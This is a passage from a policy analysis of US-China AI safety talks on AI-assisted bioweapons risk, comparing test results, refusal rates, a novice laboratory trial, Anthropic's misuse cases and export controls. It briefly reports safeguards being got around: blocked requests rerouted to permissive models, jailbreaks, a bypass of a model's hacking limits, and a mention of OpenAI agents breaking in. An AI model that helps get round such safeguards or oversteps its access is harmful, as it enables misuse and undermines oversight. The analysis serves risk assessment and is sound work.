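The agreement has therefore lasted, but it has not been reliable in a crisis. The EP-3 collision happened three years after the two sides signed it, and China suspended the meetings for some 20 months when relations were at their worst. An expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) says that regular dialogue could help reduce miscalculation and friction. That is plausible, but the survival of the meetings is not evidence that dangerous encounters became rarer. The case shows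 that officials can restart a suspended arrangement more easily when its rules, participants and tasks are already in place.

AI agents that accidentally enter foreign networks could give the incident channel a similar supply of cases. Biological attacks prepared with AI should remain rare, so a group that waited for them would have nothing to review. The group would need regular work, such as comparing how each country tests new models for biological misuse. Otherwise, it might become another channel that nobody has practised using.

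### What the sceptics would still accept

McGuire is less dismissive of the talks than his language about Beijing suggests. He agrees that a non-state actor with a biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. After the September summit, he said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

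McGuire differs from the supporters of parallel action because he wants the talks to lead eventually to limits, mainly on China. He would first widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, so that Beijing feared American models enough to bargain. His own evidence gives a reason to doubt this would work. If Chinese strategists believe that strong powers use arms control to protect their advantages, a larger American advantage would make any offer look more like a trap. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating "from 'behind'", and thinks AI may follow the same pattern. McGuire could answer that China has never faced a gap as large as the one he proposes.

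R Street welcomes crisis channels, voluntary norms and continued conversation, but it opposes binding limits on either side, which makes it sceptical of McGuire's goal as well as of Beijing. It also thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety. Harding is less enthusiastic about the talks and thinks officials should doubt any safeguard they cannot enforce or verify. An exchange of testing methods would satisfy R Street, but Harding might reasonably ask how anyone would know whether China used what it learned.

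On the Chinese side, Li Yan favours the most cooperation. Li, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, warns against using safety standards as weapons, but calls holding talks at all a significant and positive signal. In *中美AI博弈*, published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, Li suggests that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and work through extreme scenarios together. Xie and Wu also accept discussion of specific risks. Chen seems to expect little beyond political theatre.

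Those who disagree with the sceptics often cite changes since 2024. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* concedes that Beijing may use the talks as a pretext to complain about export controls, but argues that advances in AI have made China more attentive to its dangers. The contributor sees a "small but genuine possibility" of an initial consensus on screening synthetic DNA or on safeguards for models. Most of the American sceptics could share this hope without changing their view of China.

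The talks could also disappoint even if both governments meant well. Asia Society notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy on AI risk, and that China has a similar problem. Guo told CNA in November that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over diverted Nvidia chips set Trump's officials against one another. She said China does not "really know who they can talk to". Naming one American official to lead the technical work might fix that, but more pressure on Beijing would not.

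There may be little time for either approach. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat measures once the new members take their seats in January. The trade truce also expires that month.

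## Whether American and Chinese testers see the same biological risk

Joint risk assessment requires American and Chinese experts to find the same risk, even if their governments trust each other. Testers in both countries have published similar results on AI models' knowledge of biology and how readily the models answer dangerous questions. There is much less public evidence on whether the models of 2026 would help someone make a biological weapon. The largest public laboratory trial used American models from mid-2025 and found no clear effect.

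### Written tests

The most detailed Chinese results come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers and seven areas of risk, one of which is biology and chemistry. The researchers used automated benchmarks, though they acknowledge that trials with people would measure the risk more directly. They treat a high score as a reason to test a model more closely.

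| Skill tested | Human experts | Best American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in written laboratory procedures | 38.4% | 45.1% | 21.6% |
| Answering questions about experiments that went wrong | 79.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Planning molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA) | 60.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Knowledge related to biological hazards | 60.5% | 87.7% | 86.3% |

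The best American and Chinese models scored within four points of each other on three of these tests. The American models had a large lead only in finding errors. Models from both countries did worse than experts at planning cloning but much better on hazard-related knowledge.

The result on hazard-related knowledge is less alarming than it looks. The expert score comes from two people, who worked without outside sources. All 18 models outscored them, including small ones that anyone can run cheaply, so the test can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

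The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models in chemistry and biology among other fields, describes a similar trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with AI systems matching or surpassing human experts in a growning number of areas. But SecureBio, the American non-profit that developed a widely used virology test, says in its *2025 in Review* that how such scores translate into real-world risk is an open question.

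The Shanghai laboratory has since tested newer models, but not for biology, where its results still date from July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February, including hacking, persuasion and self-replication. The update tested 13 models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and several leading Chinese systems.

### A laboratory trial with novices

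While the Shanghai researchers were publishing their scores, an American team was observing people attempting the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Luca Righetti, whose model of bioterrorism risk appeared earlier, was a senior author.

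The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone on five harmless tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond training in safety and in using AI.

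The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of whether AI helped or hindered.

The partial results favoured the AI group. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

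After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, but they estimated the chance that AI helped at about 86%.

That uncertainty is wide enough to change a decision. For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a multiplier of about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In the worked example with invented numbers, Team A expected 1,000 deaths over ten years without AI and would not accept more than 1,000 extra. AI would reduce that total by 310 deaths at the bottom of the interval but add 1,350 at the top, in which case the team would have to reject the AI model.

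The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants in the AI group struggled with molecular cloning, partly because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A newer model that made fewer such mistakes might help more. Models were also weak at planning cloning in the Shanghai laboratory's written tests, so testers in both countries have reason to measure this skill again.

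Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell over the weeks. If novices need to see someone handle the equipment, more accurate text from a model may help them only up to a point.

People may also now use AI differently from the participants, who asked a model questions and did the work themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological programs, from planning an experiment to running automated laboratory equipment. A trial of agents would have to measure how much of the work a person still needs to do.

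The trial also did not include trained scientists or organised groups. A trained scientist may gain less from AI than a novice but start much closer to success, so a small improvement for the scientist could add more to the total risk than a larger one for the novice.

### How much practical skill matters

Critics who think the risk is overstated have long argued that testers pay too much attention to what models know. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for analysis of the whole chain of steps leading to an attack, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities. It also recommends focusing on models built or adapted for biology instead of testing every general-purpose model.

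In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue the opposite. They think safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can sometimes manage difficult laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about biology, because a novice working with living organisms also has to keep them alive and uncontaminated.

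In the American trial, more than 90% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks, even with a free laboratory and eight weeks to practise, which fits the critics' view that knowledge alone is not enough. But five people succeeded with no guidance except the internet, and Brent and McKelvey could reply that a group of attackers needs only one such person.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a position between them. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds that general-purpose models can produce laboratory instructions and help fix failed experiments, but that how much this adds to real-world risk remains very uncertain because of the practical barriers to making a weapon.

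This disagreement does not follow national lines, which should help a joint assessment. The Shanghai researchers say that trials with people are the most direct measure of the risk, and Hong and colleagues also call for tests in the physical world. Experts from the two countries could agree that they need better laboratory evidence even if they still disagree about what it will show.

### What models refuse to answer

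The evidence on refusals is more consistent. The Shanghai laboratory gave each model 600 requests that described biological misuse in technical language and counted how many it refused. It ran three models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so it had ten results for American models and ten for Chinese ones. Nine of the ten Chinese refusal rates were lower than the lowest American one. The Chinese rates averaged about 25% and the American rates about 68%.

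| Model | Developer's country | Refused technical requests | Refused openly harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | US | 95.6% | 89.9% |
| o4-mini | US | 74.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 64.6% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 50.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | China | 19.0% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 12.8% | 54.9% |

The national pattern is weaker for questions whose harmful purpose is obvious. DeepSeek-R1 refused twice as many of these as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Both a company's choices and its country therefore matter, and a government that wanted its developers to do better could point to domestic examples.

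A year later, CAISI found a similar gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, reports American government tests of an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, often made its answers less detailed.

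The comparison partly reflects how CAISI ran the models. The testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers, but they used the American models with the extra filters that the companies include in their public versions. Z.ai's service might therefore refuse more than the downloaded copy did. The choice was reasonable for judging misuse, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 too. CAISI adds that users can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse, so its results show the least an attacker could obtain.

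The testers also measured whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. This gap is important because wrong answers often misled the novices in the laboratory trial. On a general test of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.0% to 83.0% for three leading American models. It clearly knows a lot of science, but the test doesn't measure how useful it would be to someone making a weapon.

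Chinese officials might dismiss a critical report from an American agency as an attack on a competitor, but they would find it harder to dismiss the same pattern in results from a laboratory in Shanghai. The two sets of tests agree despite using different questions and different generations of models, so a joint group could start from that finding.

The gap may be narrowing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, announced in a May 2026 post, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused more than other Chinese models also suggests improvement. But GLM-5.2 was also probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so better refusals do not necessarily mean less danger.

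American testers have not always examined powerful new Chinese models for biological risk. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and concentrated on hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Both documents are dated after June, when the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause its publications, so the pause was either short or incomplete.

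### Scientists who used Claude

Written tests cannot show who asks for help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm, and it withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents.

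In the first case, scientists reached Claude through a platform that concealed their location. They wanted help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. The platform's developer then routed such requests to other companies' more permissive models.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest models, and the company judges that those models mainly gave clerical help with data, study design and writing.

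The filters let the other three cases through. One user drafted a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The proposed research on pox viruses focused on weakening a virus. The last two researchers worked on toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so they did not block most of this work.

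These cases show that scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service will go to some trouble to use American models for sensitive research. They don't show that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat is imminent.

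The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the cases as "potential plots", a stronger description than Anthropic's own. It also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

Anthropic also has an interest in how governments read its findings. It argues that companies should verify their users' identities and offer the most powerful biological abilities only to trusted customers. Elsewhere in the report, it accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called illicit distillation.

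Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on Claude's answers. If this is true, the biological abilities of American and Chinese models are partly connected. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. An assessment of an American model might help predict what a Chinese model could soon do. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Chinese experts would want to check the claim themselves.

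Anthropic is less confident about its newest models than about older ones. Its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says the evidence no longer supports that conclusion for its current models, and it has put stricter limits on recent ones such as Claude Fable 5. In its risk reports, Anthropic also treats the production of known chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat, so a low risk estimate for entirely new weapons would not mean that the risk from known ones is also low.

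### What Chinese monitors and authorities report

Concordia AI provides the closest Chinese equivalent to a regular public record. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the platform tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Unlike a single test, regular monitoring can show whether risks are rising.

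In August 2026, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is consistent with Anthropic's growing caution. But an index that covers several kinds of risk can rise because models get better at hacking, so the announcement is only weak evidence about biological risk.

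Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had also drawn attention to risks where AI meets biology, two weeks before Xi travelled to Washington. The Chinese standards committee TC260 has issued version 3.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Asia Society had recommended version 2.0 for the talks, partly because it covers biological misuse, but American officials should now start with version 3.0.

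These frameworks identify risks for companies and officials to consider. They are not evidence of how large those risks are, so negotiators would still need test results.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, has compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, their methods overlap, but foreign testers put more emphasis on the most severe risks and on malicious intent, while Chinese testers concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese model might therefore pass many domestic safety tests without anyone having examined it closely for biological misuse.

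CAICT's way of ranking risks could also produce disagreement. It gives loss of human control over AI a "medium-low" priority because, although the harm would be very great, the near-term likelihood is low and the technology is immature. Under such a rule, the priority of a biological attack would depend heavily on how likely the assessors thought it was in the next few years. An American team that multiplied a small chance by a very large number of deaths might rank the same attack near the top.

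### Comparing skills, thresholds and attackers

The main sources of public evidence measure different things, even when the results appear to be about the same risk.

| Evidence | What the testers measured | Possible attackers | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Written biology skills and refusals | Four types, from novices to groups with hundreds of researchers | Human experts, where a score exists |
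| Hong and colleagues | Success at laboratory tasks | Novices working alone | Novices with the internet but no AI |
| CAISI | Refusals and the detail of answers | Anyone who can write a prompt | Other AI models |
| Anthropic | Real use of Claude | Working scientists, some in state programmes | None |

American and Chinese testing methods are more alike than the politics might suggest. The Shanghai researchers ran their biology tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI used it for some of its tests of GLM-5.2. The Shanghai laboratory also chose benchmarks that Western testers know well. Specialists from both countries could therefore understand each other's results quickly. NTI and Concordia AI have already brought evaluators together to improve such tests, with technical input from SecureBio.

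Agreement between American and Chinese testers is also weaker evidence that they are right when they use the same tools. If they get the same score on the same multiple-choice questions, they have confirmed the score but not that the questions measure the danger, so both could be wrong in the same way.

Thresholds are a bigger problem. The Shanghai researchers consider a model a concern once its troubleshooting score reaches that of human experts. By that standard, OpenAI's o4-mini was already a concern in July 2025, because it beat the experts at finding errors. That summer, Hong and colleagues gave novices the leading models from OpenAI and two other companies and found no clear increase in completed work. An official relying on the Chinese tests would have reason to worry about that generation of models, while one relying on the American trial might not.

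The Shanghai laboratory uses two thresholds for hacking, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable harm. The researchers think that deciding whether a model has crossed the red line requires expert judgment as well as automated scores. The two countries could copy this arrangement for biology and agree on when to examine a model more closely before trying to agree on how much risk is too much.

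They would also have to agree on how to combine scores. One of the Shanghai laboratory's biology measures averages four results, so a model scores as safer if it refuses more requests or knows less. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scores about 64 out of 100 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning about 53, even though Claude refused more of the technical requests. Llama scores higher only because it knew less about biological hazards and toxic proteins. Refusals still make up about two-thirds of Llama's score, and users can remove them from an open-weight model. Separate scores for knowledge and refusals, which the laboratory also published, would be more useful to two governments with different views on open-weight models.

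The choice of attackers is the hardest to settle by testing. The Shanghai researchers describe four types. The largest is a group of hundreds of scientists with good facilities, which could describe a state programme. Hong and colleagues studied individuals with almost no training. The diplomatic proposals focus on terrorists, who could fall anywhere between these two, so results from novices can't be assumed to apply to them.

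Anthropic's cases fall outside those proposals because they involve working scientists, several of them with links to states. A joint assessment limited to terrorists would exclude them. If an assessment included them, American and Chinese officials would have to judge whether government-supported laboratories were doing medical research or preparing weapons.

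## What each government stands to gain and lose

Both governments would be safer if terrorists could not use AI to make a biological weapon, but each has reasons to withhold what it knows about its own models. Washington wants to stay ahead in AI, while Beijing wants to catch up and to protect the open-weight models that spread Chinese technology abroad. These aims have already led to disputes over American models and chips, and they would make either side hesitate to share worrying results from testing its models for biological risks.

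### What Washington wants

Scott Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent ranked this above safety and job losses. Trump expressed a similar view in July, when he told reporters that he did not want to restrict American AI companies so much that "we come in second to China", according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

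If Bessent is also right that China is talking only because the United States leads, losing that lead would reduce Washington's bargaining power as well as American sales. American officials therefore have two reasons to be careful about revealing how their best models perform, even on safety tests.

Washington would also like other countries to adopt its practices. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that in June the administration and leading AI executives discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards around the G7 summit. This is compatible with Trump's opposition to global regulation if American agencies and companies write the standards and other countries adopt them voluntarily. In biology, this goal favours exchanging testing methods over writing a joint report, because American tests might become the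 usual reference, while a joint report would require Washington to negotiate its estimates with Beijing.

Talks on biology would probably help the United States most with open-weight models. Bessent told Axios in September that he expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models". American agencies can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but they can't recall it if the results are bad. Only the developer can filter its training data or strengthen its safeguards before release, and Beijing is better placed than Washington to require these steps.

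### What Beijing wants

China wants to help write the rules for AI. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing supports a process centred on the United Nations, which would give China a formal say that an American-led process might not.

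On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, the social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that before "substantive" talks the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, presumably those it would expect Chinese companies to follow. The account also wanted the participants to decide jointly which risks were real security threats and which were only technological competition. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, a longer version of the same story, adds the account's charge that Washington was turning its own safety limits into global default rules.

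Beijing did not insist on this condition, and He Lifeng met Bessent for the first session three weeks later. But the demand suggests that China would reject an assessment that examined Chinese models more closely than American ones.

China also wants stable relations, partly to avoid more controls on chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing attributes the latest restrictions to divisions within the American administration and so wants to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump. In August, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese officials were drafting possible responses to American measures but were not preparing immediate action against American AI developers. The AI dialogue helps Beijing by giving the two leaders another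 reason to stay on good terms, even if it produces little on safety.

It is harder to judge how much Beijing fears terrorists using AI. Chinese scholars list terrorism among the shared risks, and China's AI regulator has mentioned biology, but senior officials have spoken more about hacking. State security minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Chinese officials could agree that AI-assisted bioterrorism is dangerous and still want to discuss American cyber capabilities first.

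### Access to American models

Chinese users had limited access to the leading American models before the governments agreed to talk. In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing US national security. A lawyer quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. An executive estimated Anthropic's lost revenue at the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

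In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to the US government and more than 40 companies and organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. That month, at a meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give Beijing access too. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, says this was not an official Chinese request. The approach still alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, and some in the administration took it as a sign that Beijing would try every route to the model.

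The Chinese officials described in The Business Times, by contrast, thought someone could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic had refused China access for normal purposes. The episode suggests that Washington would be suspicious of a Chinese biology expert who asked to examine a closed American model, even if the request came at an unofficial meeting and was meant to check the model's safeguards.

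The US government then restricted access itself. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced AI model.

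China was only part of the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that limited the model's use for hacking. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia might obtain the models. Fortune (2026) relays a report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but it also notes that Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with the company. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported that the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" on 26 June.

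The order treated access to a model as an export even when the user never received a copy, which is a new legal claim. If Washington applied it to a joint biological test, Chinese testers might need a licence just to send questions to an American model. The order also gave companies a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, so another developer that found a biological weakness might hesitate to report it, even to its own government.

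### Distillation

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. Besides accusing seven laboratories, Anthropic has singled out the technology company Alibaba, which it says accessed Claude illicitly. In July, after the Beijing company Moonshot released a model said to rival some of the best American systems, Bessent threatened to sanction developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry answered in August that it would take "all necessary measures".

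US intelligence agencies joined the accusations in September. According to InternetUA's *У Китаї заявили про ризики конфіденційності для користувачів ШІ компанії Anthropic* (2026), they alleged that Chinese developers had used distillation on an industrial scale, and that this had cut Beijing's development costs and strengthened its abilities in cyber operations and military technology.

Yuyuantantian replied on 19 September that Anthropic was the one putting users' data at risk. It cited a report in which Anthropic acknowledged giving intelligence agencies technical indicators of suspected distillation. The Straits Times' *China state TV affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks* reports that the account also found two Anthropic job advertisements listing a preference for Mandarin or Russian speakers with US top-secret clearance. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国* reports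 that, in the same post, the account accused American executives of calling for a slowdown only to slow their rivals.

These accusations affect what an American company would be willing to share from a biological test. A full record contains thousands of questions and answers, which another developer could use as training data. The company could reduce that risk by sharing only total scores, but Chinese experts would then find it harder to check them.

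### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the Commerce Department published a rule against renting out advanced American chips to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been using data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models on chips they could not import (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

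Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. The rule also covers companies from other countries on an American control list, including Russia and Iran, and requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre changes its customers.

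Beijing replied on 17 November. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reported that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of using export controls to hold back Chinese high-tech companies.

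The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent heads the Treasury, so he invites China to discuss shared risks while leading a department that limits China's computing power. Chinese officials who suspect that safety talks are a way to contain China would notice this.

The dispute did not stop the talks. Two days after the ministry's threat, Xi welcomed Trump warmly and, according to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI. This fits Garcia Herrero's explanation, because China may have held back hoping Trump would prevent further controls.

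It is less clear how much China would offer in return for fewer restrictions. Bessent said after the summit that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can legally buy, because they were trying to develop their own. TechRadar also quotes him as saying that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, permission to buy more H200s would give China little reason to make concessions. But Beijing's anger over the new rule suggests that it still values rented access to American chips. Most American proposals would keep such bargains out of the AI dialogue anyway.

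### Open-weight models

Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face supported their case when it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and said that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

American restrictions may also have helped Chinese companies commercially. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers already offered cheaper models and could now present them as more reliable too. Anthropic's customers lost access to their models overnight, but a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US government orders.

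The case for open-weight release is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A company that uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in its software can often repair it quickly, whereas vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen take much longer to prepare and distribute. An official could therefore support open-weight release for cybersecurity and still want developers to remove dangerous biological material first.

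Filtering the training data, as the London scientists proposed, might let Chinese companies keep most of the benefits of releasing open-weight models. Beijing would find this easier to accept than a demand to keep models closed. Washington would have to show that it was worried about pathogens rather than market share, which it could do by asking American developers of open-weight models to meet the same standard.

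### Who gains if the two sides disclose their test results

If each government has tested whether its country's most capable models can help people develop biological weapons, it can share the results with the other government or withhold them. The choice has different consequences for the two countries because American experts can download most leading Chinese models, but Chinese experts can't download the leading American ones.

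| Who discloses | Consequences for the United States | Consequences for China |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Learns about unreleased Chinese models; reveals abilities of its closed models | Learns about models it cannot examine; may give critics evidence against open-weight release |
| Only the United States | Helps China strengthen its defences; gets nothing back and may reveal part of its lead | Gains information without facing scrutiny |
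| Only China | Gains information and possible grounds for sanctions | Earns credit for openness; reveals weaknesses and gets nothing back |
| Neither | Can still test downloaded Chinese models | Has to rely on what American companies publish |

A government would hold back its results if it expected to lose more than it gained by disclosing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that receiving the other side's results is worth 3 points to a government because it can improve its own defences. Disclosing its own results gains it 1 point, since an attack that the other country prevents can't spread across the border. But it also loses 2 points by giving up secrets and providing evidence that the rival may use against it, so disclosure leaves it 1 point worse off than holding back.

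| | China discloses | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| United States discloses | 2 points each | United States −1, China 3 |
| United States withholds | United States 3, China −1 | 0 points each |

The choice to disclose or withhold is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government scores 2 if both disclose and 0 if both withhold. If only one discloses, it scores −1 and the other scores 3. Each government therefore scores higher by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold even though mutual disclosure would leave them better off.

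The outcome depends on how much a government loses by disclosing its results. If that loss fell from 2 points to half a point, a government would score 3.5 by disclosing and 3 by withholding when the other disclosed. If the other withheld, the government would still gain half a point by disclosing. Each side would then share its results for its own benefit, which is how ChinaTalk expects cooperation on DNA screening to work. In general, a government withholds its results when it would lose more by disclosing them than it would gain from making the other country safer.

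Negotiators could reduce what each government would lose by exchanging general findings instead of individual answers, or by starting with older models. They could also agree that neither government would use the results to justify sanctions or new export controls. Washington would find that promise hard to make, because the June order showed how quickly it would restrict a model after learning of a weakness. Beijing would also have to trust later American officials to keep the promise, and it already expects Congress to press for stricter chip controls in January.

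Some disclosures evidently have so few drawbacks that developers make them without a deal. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published biological scores in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic described possible misuse of Claude, and Google reported that one user had tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon, as NTI noted. But these developers chose what to publish, and Anthropic had a policy argument to make. Their reports show that limited disclosure can benefit whoever makes it, but governments may still withhold their most alarming results.

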